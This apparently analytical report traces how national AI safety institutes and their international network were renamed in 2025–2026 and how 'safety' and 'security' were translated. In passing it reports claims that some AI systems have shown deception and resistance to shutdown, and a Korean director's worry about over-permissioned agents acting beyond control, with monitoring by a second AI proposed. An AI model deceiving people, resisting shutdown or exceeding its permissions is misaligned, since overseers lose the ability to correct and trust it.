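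Searches for reports of the British renaming in German, Spanish, Japanese and Korean returned only English pages. Journalists writing in those languages may still have covered it, since searches often miss short agency reports and articles behind paywalls. The searches did not cover the Chinese press, so they do not show whether Chinese journalists used *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", chose a rarer word or added the English names.

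### Coverage in English

Journalists writing in English also disagreed about what had changed, though they had nothing to translate. On 13 February 2025, the day before the announcement, the American news site Axios (2025) cited unnamed sources in reporting that Britain was preparing to replace "safety" with "security". It linked the change to the Trump administration's move away from safety as a primary goal, and quoted Vice President JD Vance's remark in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI through "hand-wringing about safety". That link was the journalists' interpretation, and Kyle did not give it as his reason.

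The headlines that followed described the change in three ways. Meyer, at the American magazine *Fortune*, reported that Britain had dropped its focus on AI safety. SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* presented the change as an addition. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* presented it as a replacement, and used "cybersecurity", which is narrower than the "security" in the new name. TechRadar also explained the difference between safety and security, under the line "Would you rather be safe or secure?", so even a publication for English speakers did not assume that its readers knew it.

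Some American commentators read too much into the word "security". Kyle had kept loss of control on the institute's agenda, which therefore still included some harms without a human perpetrator. But on the day of the announcement, the Center for AI Policy wrote that the institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator. It compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. It argued, reasonably, that AI systems might malfunction in electricity grids or financial markets, and that some had already shown deception and resistance to being shut down.

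English speakers could see the contrast between the old and new names, but it led some of them to exaggerate the change. The French Treasury's staff could not rely on that contrast, so they had to describe the institute's work instead. Their description also omits loss of control, but it is more accurate than the headlines in *Fortune* and TechRadar because it includes the argument that the institute had always focused on serious risks.

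### Canada's two official names

Canada has to name its federal institutions in both English and French. Its institute is the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in English and the *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* in French. Both names are official, so the Canadian state treats *sécurité* as the equivalent of "safety". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which leads the institute, combines the two abbreviations, CAISI and ICSIA, in its contact address. CAISI is also the abbreviation of the renamed American centre.

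The French word *sécurité* can also become "security" when translated back into English. François-Philippe Champagne, then the responsible minister, announced the Canadian institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024. In *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, an article for the research organisation CIFAR, Brooks (2024) quoted him as praising "The Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", but used "Safety" in the headline and in the text around the quotation. In the French version, Brooks (2024) quoted him using the official French name, *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*.

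The English quotation follows the French name almost word for word. Somebody most likely translated the minister's statement from French without checking the official English name, although CIFAR does not explain the difference. The translator may therefore have changed "safety" to "security" by accident, three months before Kyle did so deliberately. The same English article quotes Valérie Pisano, the head of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, using a third version, the "Canadian Institute for AI Safety". If that is also a translation, the French word became "security" in one quotation and "safety" in the other.

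The slip was easy to overlook because either word suited the institute's planned work. Canada's National Research Council would direct research on government priorities such as cybersecurity and national security. CIFAR would run a separate programme with 27 million Canadian dollars, and Brooks said Canadian researchers had already begun to study subjects including privacy and the safe use of AI in health care. In its French announcement, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada mainly illustrated the risks with examples of deliberate misuse: disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference.

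Canadian texts from before February 2025 use the same terms for the British and Canadian institutes. In English, the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence safety* refers to the two countries' "respective AI Safety Institutes". In French, a CIFAR release of November 2024, *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'IA* (Newswire.ca), includes Canada among the few countries, such as Britain and the United States, with an *institut pour la sécurité de l'IA*. CIFAR left the international network's name in English, while the ministry translated it with *sécurité*, so Canadian writers had no single rule for foreign names.

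After the British renaming, the Canadian government used the institute's new name but still described its work in terms of safety. On 30 July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would contribute 1 million Canadian dollars to the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute. The government called the institutes counterparts, said that they were working on common responses to "safety risks", and described the project as work to keep advanced systems safe. It used both institutes' names throughout the release and did not comment on the difference.

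In ordinary French, that difference would disappear again, since both institutes would be an *institut de la sécurité de l'IA*. A search found no French version of the July release, so it is unclear whether the Canadian government translated the new British name or left it in English. Either way, it would not have had to correct its earlier French texts, since the phrase CIFAR used for the British institute in November 2024 was still an accurate translation after February 2025. For the same reason, if Canada ever followed Britain in changing "Safety" to "Security", it could change only the English name.

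### The OECD's account of a broader mandate

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, maintains a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. One of its analysts added the British institute on 17 July 2026 and updated the entry eleven days later. According to the entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), Britain renamed the institute to reflect a broader mandate covering safety and security risks.

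The entry dates the renaming to January 2025, and repeats the mistake in its longer description. Kyle gave the correct date, 14 February 2025, in his letter to Chi Onwurah. The error has little effect on what the change meant, but it places the decision before the Paris summit, which several journalists used to explain the renaming.

The British government described the mandate differently. In his written statement to Parliament, Kyle said the new name reflected priorities the institute had always had. In both accounts the institute continued to work on safety, but they differ on whether security was new to the mandate.

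| | British government, February 2025 | OECD entry, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security work | Already the institute's focus | Added to the original focus on safety |
| Purpose of the new name | To describe the existing focus better | To reflect a broader mandate |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Outside the institute's focus | Absent |

The evidence favours the British account on most of the subjects that the OECD lists as additions. The OECD's entry names AI-enabled threats to cybersecurity, offensive capabilities and hostile uses of AI systems, but the institute had already planned or begun such work in 2023. The entry does not mention the criminal misuse team, which was the main addition of 2025.

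SC Media UK's headline and MLex's phrase "broadened role" suggest an interpretation similar to the OECD's. Someone who compared only the names and knew that the institute still studies safety could understandably conclude that it had added security as a second subject. Translation does not explain the OECD's mistake, since the entry is in English and the analyst used both "safety" and "security". But the analyst's interpretation is close to the meaning of *Sicherheit* or *sécurité*, a single subject that includes accidents and attacks.

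OECD staff wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as the view of its member governments. Still, officials may consult such a database when they compare their institute with foreign ones. Those who rely on this entry would learn that Britain had widened its agenda, but not that it had excluded bias.

### The American name in translation

The American renaming avoids these problems with a shared noun. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation becomes the *Zentrum für KI-Standards und Innovation* in German, the *Centro de Estándares e Innovación en IA* in Spanish, and 人工智能标准与创新中心 (*rengong zhineng biaozhun yu chuangxin zhongxin*) in Chinese. A Korean translator can use *pyojun* for standards and *hyeoksin* for innovation. In all four languages, two unrelated words replace the word for safety, so even someone who read only a headline would notice the change.

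"Standards" is usually translated into French as *normes*, which can mean voluntary technical standards but also, in political debate, the rules that a state imposes on companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised voluntary standards and attacked regulation, so a French reader who took *normes* in the second sense would misunderstand him. The surrounding text would normally make the meaning clear, and readers would see in any case that *sécurité* had been dropped from the name.

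Foreign journalists probably reported the American change more clearly, but this is an inference from the wording, not a finding about the coverage. Testing it would require comparing reports from June 2025 in each language. The French Treasury's London briefs are not enough for this comparison because they cover British policy.

When the Americans removed "safety" from their centre's name, the German translation lost *Sicherheit*, which means both "safety" and "security". A German reader might conclude that the centre had given up both, although most of its tasks involve national security. The same reader might see no change in Britain, although the government had altered the institute's remit along with its name.

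## What partner institutes did with their own names, 2025 and 2026

None of the partner institutes discussed here appears to have changed "safety" to "security" in its name, as Britain did, or adopted a name with neither word, as the United States did. Their governments rarely explained why. South Korea's institute has the fullest public record, because its director spoke often about its work and mentioned the British and American renamings in a talk. For the other partners, the evidence is mainly the institutes' names and the tasks their governments gave them.

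### France and INESIA

On 31 January 2025, two weeks before Peter Kyle's speech in Munich, the French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, announced the *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, or INESIA. It is an alliance of existing public bodies. Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, reported in the news item *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) that the government set it up "without creating a new legal structure".

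Two government offices lead INESIA. One is the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the other is the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), which belongs to the economy ministry. The members are:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing;
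- PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation.

In its account of the launch, LNE (2025) listed three missions for the institute: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. By Lin and colleagues' test of intent, the first is mainly a safety task and the second mainly a security task, while regulation can deal with either. LNE itself had already evaluated AI systems more than 1,500 times, including systems that process language, process images or control robots.

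The French government gave two reasons for founding INESIA, national security and public trust. LNE and Campus France both mention national security. On trust, Chappaz said the institute would help people use AI with confidence, according to Indiplomacy, a website that credits its report to the French foreign ministry. A government document, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), also presents INESIA as a way to create trust, and calls it a first in Europe. "Europe" may mean only the European Union here, since Britain had founded its institute more than a year earlier.

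*Sécurité* seems to cover both safety and security in these texts. The economy ministry, as quoted by Campus France, wanted tools to guarantee the *sécurité* of AI in fields such as medicine, education and industry. In a hospital or a school, an AI system can do harm by making a mistake or by being attacked. According to Indiplomacy, France also supplied data for the cybersecurity tests in an early international exercise, in which Singapore, Japan and Britain led joint tests of AI models in several languages.

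#### *Sûreté* in an earlier French proposal

The French government could have chosen a name closer to "safety". A year before INESIA's launch, Milo Rignell of the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, had called the British, American and Singaporean bodies *Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA*. In his paper *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), he used *sécurité* for national security and for a group of risks he separated from risks to society. The paper shows that a French policy writer could distinguish the institutes' "safety" from "security" without a long explanation.

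Rignell also wrote, in January 2024, that the British and American governments had quickly adopted an approach centred on the risks that the most advanced models posed to national security. Ian Hogarth made a similar claim about UK AISI's focus thirteen months later, when he had a new name to defend. Rignell had no such motive, so his paper is useful support for the explicitness reading. However, he was summarising the two governments' approach in one sentence, and the British institute's founding paper had also included effects on society.

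The paper recommended that France begin with a *Centre d'évaluation de l'IA* to bring together existing organisations, and later create a full authority by law. INESIA resembles the first step in its structure and has *évaluation* in its name. The government used *sécurité* rather than Rignell's *sûreté*, and none of the official launch texts explains why. One possible reason is that *sécurité* is the more usual word and was already familiar to the bodies involved, since it appears in the full French names of both the SGDSN and ANSSI.

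#### INESIA's English names

French organisations and others writing in English had to decide whether *sécurité* meant "safety" or "security", and they did not agree.

| English description of INESIA | Source | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | LNE and Indiplomacy | security |
| a national institute to "assess and secure AIs" | Campus France, headline | secure |
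| an institute for "the assessment of the security of artificial intelligence" | Campus France, opening paragraph | security |
| an institute for "the evaluation and safety of AI" | Campus France, later in the article | safety |

The third version also changes the institute's task, since assessing the security of AI is narrower than assessing AI and making it secure. The two French bodies differed in the same way when they described the aims of the international network. LNE wrote that the network's members promoted "safety, inclusivity and trust", and Campus France wrote "security, inclusiveness and trust". They were probably translating the same French phrase.

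LNE and Campus France published these pages on 10 February 2025, four days before the British renaming. Because *sécurité* can mean safety as well as security, the French name is not evidence that France moved from safety to security before Britain did, though an English reader who later compared the names might have thought so.

For the same reason, France could put more emphasis on security without renaming anything. On 26 March 2025 Chappaz told the defence committee of the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, that cybersecurity and AI had become central to the country's security planning, according to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2025). She mentioned poisoned training data, deepfakes of diplomatic messages and interference in elections. She also said the SGDSN, ANSSI and the DGE were taking part in the government's work on digital threats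 to defence.

A defence committee held the hearing and would be expected to ask about defence, so the hearing cannot show how INESIA divided its time between accidents and attacks. The minister had placed INESIA partly under a defence secretariat, so the British government's stated concern with weapons, cyberattacks and crime would hardly have seemed strange to her. This is an inference from INESIA's structure and her testimony, not a French statement about the British change.

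### South Korea

South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024, eleven weeks before the British renaming. The Korean name, 인공지능안전연구소 (*ingong jineung anjeon yeonguso*), uses *anjeon* for "safety". Korea AISI uses the name "AI Safety Institute" on its English website, where it divides its work into policy, assessment, technical research and collaboration.

The name also appears in law. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, allows the science minister to operate an institute under this name. It defines "AI safety" as a state in which people's lives, bodies and property are protected from risks connected with AI, and in which society has a basis for trusting AI. The article assigns the institute six tasks:

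- defining and analysing risks;
- studying safety policy;
- studying criteria and methods for evaluation;
- researching safety technology and standards;
- cooperating with other countries;
- helping to make AI systems safe under another article of the act.

The definition covers harm whether or not it was intended, so the institute can study both attacks and accidents under the word *anjeon*, much as the British institute did under "safety" in 2023.

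#### The director's account of the foreign renamings

Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, is the only official of a partner institute discussed here who is known to have publicly recorded both renamings. *보다 안전한 AI 생태계와 디지털 시민의식* ("A safer AI ecosystem and digital citizenship"; Kim, 2025), his slides for a talk in autumn 2025, lists ten members of the international network. Beside the British institute he wrote "AI Security Institute" and February 2025, and beside the American one "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" and June 2025. He left both names in English and marked no other member as renamed.

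On the next slide, Kim explained how his institute related to three Korean terms. He translated *anjeon* as "AI safety", *boan* as "AI security" and *anbo* as "national security". He also distinguished the causes of a risk from the range of its effects, and listed three kinds of risk: defective AI, misuse of AI, and harm to society as a whole. The order of the slides suggests the foreign renamings prompted this explanation, though he may just have wanted to define his terms for an audience outside the field.

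The slides contain no judgement on either renaming. They show that the South Korean institute had noticed both changes and that its director could express the difference in ordinary Korean, so the language barrier cannot explain why the institute kept its name. They are weaker evidence about other countries, because Kim may not have checked every partner's current name. His list gives France's member as Inria, although INESIA had existed since January.

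He came closer to giving a view on the substance in October 2025, when he told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that leading institutes were turning from hypothetical dangers to malicious uses of AI. It is unclear from the published summary whether he welcomed this trend.

Kim still included social harms among the risks of AI. Elsewhere in the 2025 talk he discussed discrimination, plagiarism, emotional attachment to chatbots and the dominance of English online. One of his examples of discriminatory AI was the algorithm used in 2020 to replace A-level exams, the main school-leaving tests in England. The talk was partly about digital citizenship, so these subjects may not all be part of the institute's research. But he was speaking as its director, eight months after Kyle had ruled out bias as a subject for the British institute.

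#### The institute's work up to late 2026

In January 2025 the institute's first mission was a general one, to build a system for identifying, analysing and countering hidden risks in AI with help from companies such as LG, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. By autumn 2026 it was testing Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action, according to Jeong Hyeon-jeong's *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (2026) ("AI takes a 'stress test' too"), written after a visit to the institute. Cybersecurity and national security are security subjects in ordinary English, but the institute studied them under a name that means "safety".

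Kim described wider concerns on 19 November 2026, shortly before the institute's second anniversary, in an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* ("AI risks are only beginning; even people who do not use it become victims"). He was most worried about AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs or using outside services. An agent with too many permissions could delete files or spend money even if nobody meant harm, and the damage could reach people who had never used AI. He wanted a person to approve actions that would be hard to reverse, a second AI system to monitor the agent, and a log that investigators could examine after an accident.

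These are safety problems by the test of intent. In the same interview, Kim said that for cyberattacks it was no longer enough to test a model on separate security questions, and that the institute had to test whether the model could find a weakness, enter a system and reach its goal. He also said that evaluating a model that helped somebody make dangerous chemicals would require different specialists from evaluating one that made teenagers addicted. The British government would probably have called the chemical risk a security risk in 2025, but its new description of UK AISI did not obviously cover addiction.

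The institute had also evaluated models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products are built. It helped check AI systems before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly began to use them, and it worked with a research body in Singapore to study the safety of AI agents. Kim wanted foreign governments to accept Korean test results so companies would not have to repeat similar tests in each country. But he also thought local testing was needed, because the same model can give safer answers in one language than in another.

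Kim stressed that the institute could not approve or stop the release of a model. It gives evidence to companies and the government, which then decide. It also could not make developers hand over new models for testing, and he told Kim Dong-won that South Korea would have to secure access through diplomacy and new rules.

He planned to bring the institute closer to the public. It hoped to open an online portal as early as the start of 2027, where people could report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the responsible authority. On 12 November 2026 the institute and the science ministry had already started a group of 80 people to report errors and dangerous cases. The institute would verify the reports, use them in its research and share them with the companies concerned. This kind of service fits *anjeon*, with its promise to protect ordinary people, better than it would fit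 a name about national security.

#### Staff and money

In September 2026 the institute had six staff doing technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), an article in the Korean business newspaper Edaily (이데일리). It also had less money and computing power than the British, American and Japanese institutes. The staff counts depend on who qualifies as an evaluator, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

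Kim had told Yoo a year earlier that the institute's funding would rise sharply in 2026 and that he would use it to expand testing. The science ministry planned to spend 27.4 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, 36% more than in 2026. This covers the whole field, including work on deepfakes and ethics, so only part of it could go to the institute. It was 0.3% of the ministry's budget, as Park Jong-jin reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (2026). The ministry planned to spend 224 times as much on improving AI and its infrastructure, up from 36 times as much in 2024.

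Lee Ju-hee, a member of parliament for the governing Democratic Party, obtained these figures from the ministry. Park's article linked the need for more money to hacking and to agents that escape human control. In this spending debate, *anjeon* again covered both deliberate attacks and accidents.

#### Other Korean bodies that deal with security

South Korea gave AI security more attention in 2026, but through a different organisation, the National AI Strategy Committee. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said on 31 August that the links between AI and *anbo*, or national security, had become more important since the appearance of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found a software flaw people had missed for 27 years. According to *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져⋯정책 설계 넘어 성과 내야"* (Choi and Ahn, 2026), the committee followed such developments mainly through its special committee on security.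 It was also testing a permanent scheme for reporting and fixing software weaknesses.

Eight days later the committee announced that it would make *boan*, technical security, a basic principle at every stage from a model's development to its operation. It also promised to support AI for defence, as Park wrote in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다* (2026). Korean officials therefore used all three words, and assigned much of the work on *boan* and *anbo* to the committee. Because the safety institute was not the only government body working on AI security, they had less reason to rename it, though no official gave this as the reason for keeping its name.

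### Japan

Japan founded its institute in February 2024, a year before the British renaming, and named it AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (*AI sēfuti insutityūto*). The name consists entirely of borrowed words, with *sēfuti* used instead of the native word *anzen*. To copy the British change, Japan would only have to replace *sēfuti* with *sekyuriti*.

Japan's institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which also works on information security. Like the French government, the Japanese government connected its institute to an existing security organisation, but it used the word for safety in the name. Japan also took part in cybersecurity work as one of the leaders of the joint tests to which France contributed.

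Kim's list from autumn 2025 gives the original English abbreviation for Japan's institute and no new name. This is only indirect evidence that Japan had kept the name until then, since it comes from a foreign director's slide. The Korean comparison of September 2026 placed Japan ahead of South Korea in money and computing power, but that does not show how Japan balanced safety and security.

### Singapore, India and Australia

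Singapore, India and Australia all use English in government, so officials there could see at once what Britain had changed. All three used "safety" in the names of their own institutes, though they chose those names at different times.

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2024, before Britain dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. Kim still listed the centre as "Singapore AISI" in 2025. Singapore's work covered both safety and security. It helped lead the multilingual tests that included cybersecurity, and a Singaporean research body later worked with South Korea on the safety of agents.

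India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025, within days of INESIA and about two weeks before Kyle's speech, so it could not have been responding to the renaming. India was also under less pressure to keep its institute's name in line with those of the network's ten members, because it was not one of them. Kim's slides mention India only as the host of the summit planned for February 2026.

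Australia provides the clearest test because it had no existing institute to rename. Its government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after the British renaming and more than five months after the American one. It chose "safety" even though it could have called the new body a security institute or copied the American emphasis on standards and innovation.

A limited search found no official comment on either renaming from Japan, Singapore, India or Australia, though their officials may have commented in meetings, interviews or documents that it missed. This report therefore infers their reactions from names and dates. The inference is strongest for Australia, which chose its institute's name after both changes.

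### English-using and one-word partners compared

The institutes' names do not show that governments working in English were more likely than the others to copy the British change. That pattern would be expected if the lack of separate words for safety and security in some languages had strongly influenced the partners' response, because governments working in English could express the change easily, while those with one ordinary word for both ideas would have had little to change.

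| Partner | Can ordinary words show the British change? | Word in the institute's name | Name chosen | Official comment found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | No; *sûreté* can, but it is less common | *sécurité*, both | January 2025 | None |
| South Korea | Yes | *anjeon*, mainly safety | 2024 | The director recorded both renamings without judging them |
| Japan | Yes, with English loanwords | *sēfuti*, safety | February 2024 | None |
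| Singapore | Yes, in English | safety | 2024 | None |
| India | Yes, in English | safety | January 2025 | None |
| Australia | Yes | safety | November 2025 | None |

Canada kept "Safety" in its institute's official English name and *sécurité* in the French one. Language explains little about why partners kept their names, since even those that could easily have copied the British change did not. It may still have affected how easily people noticed or discussed the change, but the institutes' names don't show whether it did.

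The comparison is limited because France is the only country in the table whose ordinary word covers both "safety" and "security" and so hides the British change. One case cannot represent all countries with such a word. Germany founded its institute only in 2026, under an English name that includes both words. The table also divides countries by language too neatly. Many Indians read government news in Hindi, in which *suraksha* can mean either safety or security, and Mandarin, which also uses one word for both, is an official language of Singapore.

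The French language may have made it easier for the government to adopt the British priorities without making its institute's name inaccurate, because *sécurité* already covered attacks, accidents and national security. South Korea had similar freedom because its law defined *anjeon* by the harm to people, whatever the cause. In both countries, a wide definition mattered more than how many words the language had for these meanings.

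South Korea probably also had a legal reason to keep the name. The AI Basic Act names the institute, so parliament would most likely have to amend the act to change the name formally, whereas the British and American ministers could simply announce their changes. Cost is a less convincing explanation. INESIA has no separate legal structure, so renaming it should be fairly cheap, while renaming the South Korean institute would have meant changing documents and websites when it had only six evaluators. Neither government has said that cost influenced its decision.

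The age of the institutes may also have mattered. South Korea's had been open for less than three months when Britain renamed its institute, and INESIA was two weeks old. Changing their names so soon would have confused the companies and foreign partners that had just learned them. Until December 2025, the international network also had "AI Safety Institutes" in its title, which gave members a reason to keep the term even if their work was changing.

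The partners had less domestic political reason to change their names. Kyle wanted a name that matched the British institute's existing work and made clear that it did not police speech or bias. Kim's institute was preparing to take reports of harm from the public, and he still included teenage addiction among the risks that needed testing, so a name about security would have described its work less well. Howard Lutnick had attacked regulation and censorship when he announced the new American name. Australia adopted the word "safety" less than six months later, even though a partner that wanted to please Washington might have avoided it.

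## The international network drops "safety", December 2025

In early December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", though most partners kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes.

### The proposal that failed in July 2025

The members had already considered a new name five months earlier, when the heads of the institutes met in Vancouver alongside a machine-learning conference. Kim Myung-joo, the director of South Korea's institute, said in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) that there was a proposal to rename the network after the British and American institutes changed their names, but the members did not approve it because some objected. It is unclear who made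 the proposal, who opposed it or what the new name would have been.

This is the best evidence that the members disagreed about the word "safety". It comes from Kim, whom the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists among the representatives at the Vancouver meeting. Every member except Kenya took part. The department's account still described the meeting's purpose as advancing "AI safety science".

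Kim also told Yoo that members would keep working together on safety research even though their national approaches were diverging. Britain would take over leadership of the network from the United States after November.

### The decision in San Diego

The American centre, CAISI, hosted the next meeting in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. On 8 December, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the new name from a draft document, which attributed the change to a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. UK AISI issued a statement the same day, and the British government published a press release on 9 December.

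The network kept the same ten members. Britain became its coordinator and was to help shape rigorous methods for measuring AI. Britain's role did not depend on the renaming, since Kim had mentioned the change of leadership in July, just after the members rejected a new name.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official reasons. The government said that the network's priorities were evolving and that the science of measurement and evaluation had to keep pace with the technology. It added that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and that adoption would bring innovations and jobs. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called trust "a necessity". Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director, argued that evaluation had to be global because companies were developing and deploying advanced AI globally.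 These are reasons to work on evaluation, but they do not explain why the members had to remove "safety" from the name.

### Who wanted the new name

Yoo (2025) reported on 9 December, in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, that the change followed "UK-led calls" to abandon the old label. Kim confirmed the new name and told Yoo that its main purpose was to realign the network's priorities with the rapid changes in AI since its founding a year earlier. Kim's explanation is official, but the claim that Britain led the calls comes from the press, and it is unclear whether Kim confirmed it. The British government did not say in its announcement who had proposed the change.

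Britain did have an obvious motive, since its AI Security Institute would otherwise have coordinated a network of "AI Safety Institutes". This is an inference, as is any account of how the members who had objected in July came to agree. Kim still used the word "safety", saying in the same interview that his institute was preparing a master plan for a national "AI safety ecosystem".

Two months later, the United States gave its own account. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said CAISI took part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It did not mention safety, although NIST had introduced the same network in November 2024 as an effort "to advance the science of AI safety". It also credited CAISI with founding the network, though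 the centre did not yet have that name when the network was founded.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) records that the members agreed on the new name at their fourth meeting, in San Diego, but does not explain the decision. In discussing differences between the members, the report states that the scope of AI safety ranges from the security of AI systems to law, intellectual property and personal data, and that the United States had extended it to national security. The institute's own definition of AI safety includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

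A search found no official explanation from France, Canada, Singapore, Australia or the European Commission. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, described a change of mandate as well as name in *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, whereas the British government had spoken only of priorities. Three weeks before the San Diego announcement, *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) had argued that Britain was moving away from AI safety to align itself with American priorities. If that is right, Britain's reported role in the renaming would be part of the same policy, but no British official has said so.

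### The texts of 2024 and 2025 compared

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) uses the word "safety" 16 times, including in the title, and "security" once. The British announcement of December 2025 is about as long but uses "safety" only twice, both times in the network's old name. Its one use of "security" is in the name of UK AISI. "Risk" and "risks" appear seven times in the mission statement and never in the announcement. The mission statement never uses "measurement".

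| Mission statement, November 2024 | Announcement, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Research the "risks and capabilities" of advanced AI | Measure and evaluate its capabilities | Risks omitted |
| Work towards common best practices for testing, possibly with joint tests | Align on best practices and develop rigorous ways of testing | Kept, without the joint tests |
| Share approaches to matters such as the interpretation of test results | Build internationally recognised approaches to measurement and evaluation | Reworded, without interpretation |
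| Involve countries in all regions and at all levels of development | Bring nations together and unlock AI's benefits "for everyone" | Reduced to a remark by the minister |
| Understand risks and minimise harm | Increase public trust so that people adopt AI | Replaced |
| Encourage responsible innovation and wider access to AI's benefits | Encourage innovation, jobs and opportunities for business | Kept, with a more commercial emphasis |

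The comparison is imperfect because the ten members issued the mission statement together, while the British government wrote the announcement for the press. A press release would naturally cover jobs more and research plans less, so the missing references to risk do not prove that the members agreed to stop studying it.

In the announcement, the British government also redescribed the network's past. It wrote that the network, "established in November 2024", brought its members together to build shared approaches to measuring and evaluating AI's capabilities. At the launch, the members had described their general purpose as cooperation on AI safety. Peter Kyle had likewise presented the British institute's new name in February 2025 as a description of what it already did. But this time the government also spoke of a "re-focus", which implies that something had changed.

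### Why the members chose neither word

"Measurement" and "evaluation" are easier to translate than "safety" and "security". German has *Messung* and *Bewertung*, Spanish has *medición* and *evaluación*, and Korean has *cheukjeong* and *pyeongga*. The French *mesure* can also mean a policy measure, but context would normally make the meaning clear. The members had recognised their linguistic diversity in 2024, so a name that worked in every language would have suited them.

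However, no participant has given translation as a reason, and Japan's practice is evidence against it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the Japanese original of its status report, gives the network's new name only in English, although it uses the ordinary Japanese words *sokutei* (measurement) and *hyōka* (evaluation) elsewhere. It mostly calls the network AISI国際ネットワーク (*AISI kokusai nettowāku*, "AISI international network"), even in passages where the English version uses the new name.

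That short form is older than the renaming. 築地, 柏田 and colleagues (2025), who included staff of the Japanese institute, used it in the title of a conference talk in May 2025. Since the S in AISI can stand for either "safety" or "security", a Japanese reader of the status report could easily miss that "safety" was no longer in the official name.

There is better evidence that the members wanted to avoid a dispute. In July they had disagreed about renaming the network. By December, "safety" no longer matched the British or American institute's name, and "security" would have matched the British one but not those of the members that had kept or newly chosen "safety". All ten could accept "measurement" and "evaluation" without renaming their own institutes. This is still an inference, because Kim reported the disagreement in July but did not say the members chose the new words to settle it.

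The wording also suited the US government. In July 2025, the month of the Vancouver meeting, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for work on "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", as NIST (2026) noted in a presentation. The network's new name also refers to science, measurement and evaluation. Somebody may have borrowed the phrase, but the words were not entirely new to the other members. The mission statement had referred to offices that facilitate "AI safety and evaluation", and France had put *évaluation* in the name of INESIA before the White House published its plan.

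The members' stated reason, a focus on the science of testing, is compatible with both of these political explanations. The new name accurately describes much of their joint work, which consisted of test exercises, but it fits some of their other work less well. At the launch they had announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, and in Vancouver they published a research agenda, led by Australia and Canada, on managing the risks of AI-generated content.

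### The February 2026 report and the meeting in India

The network published its first substantial text under the new name on 13 February 2026, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agreed on and five open questions. The word "safety" appears in it only in the network's old name.

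Most of the agreed points would apply to any kind of AI test. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and make their main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also consider different languages and cultures, a concern carried over from 2024, because a model's safeguards may work differently from place to place.

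One open question was whether evaluators should use "risk models", theories of how the quality they measure could lead to real-world harm. Some participants noted that evaluations do not always measure risk, for example when they record a model's performance on a public benchmark. At the launch in 2024, the members had treated understanding risk as a central purpose of their institutes. Now they left open whether an evaluation needed to be linked to a risk. The question is partly technical, because comparing two models does not require a theory of harm. But under the old name, the members would have found it harder to present a test unconnected with harm as part of the network's work.

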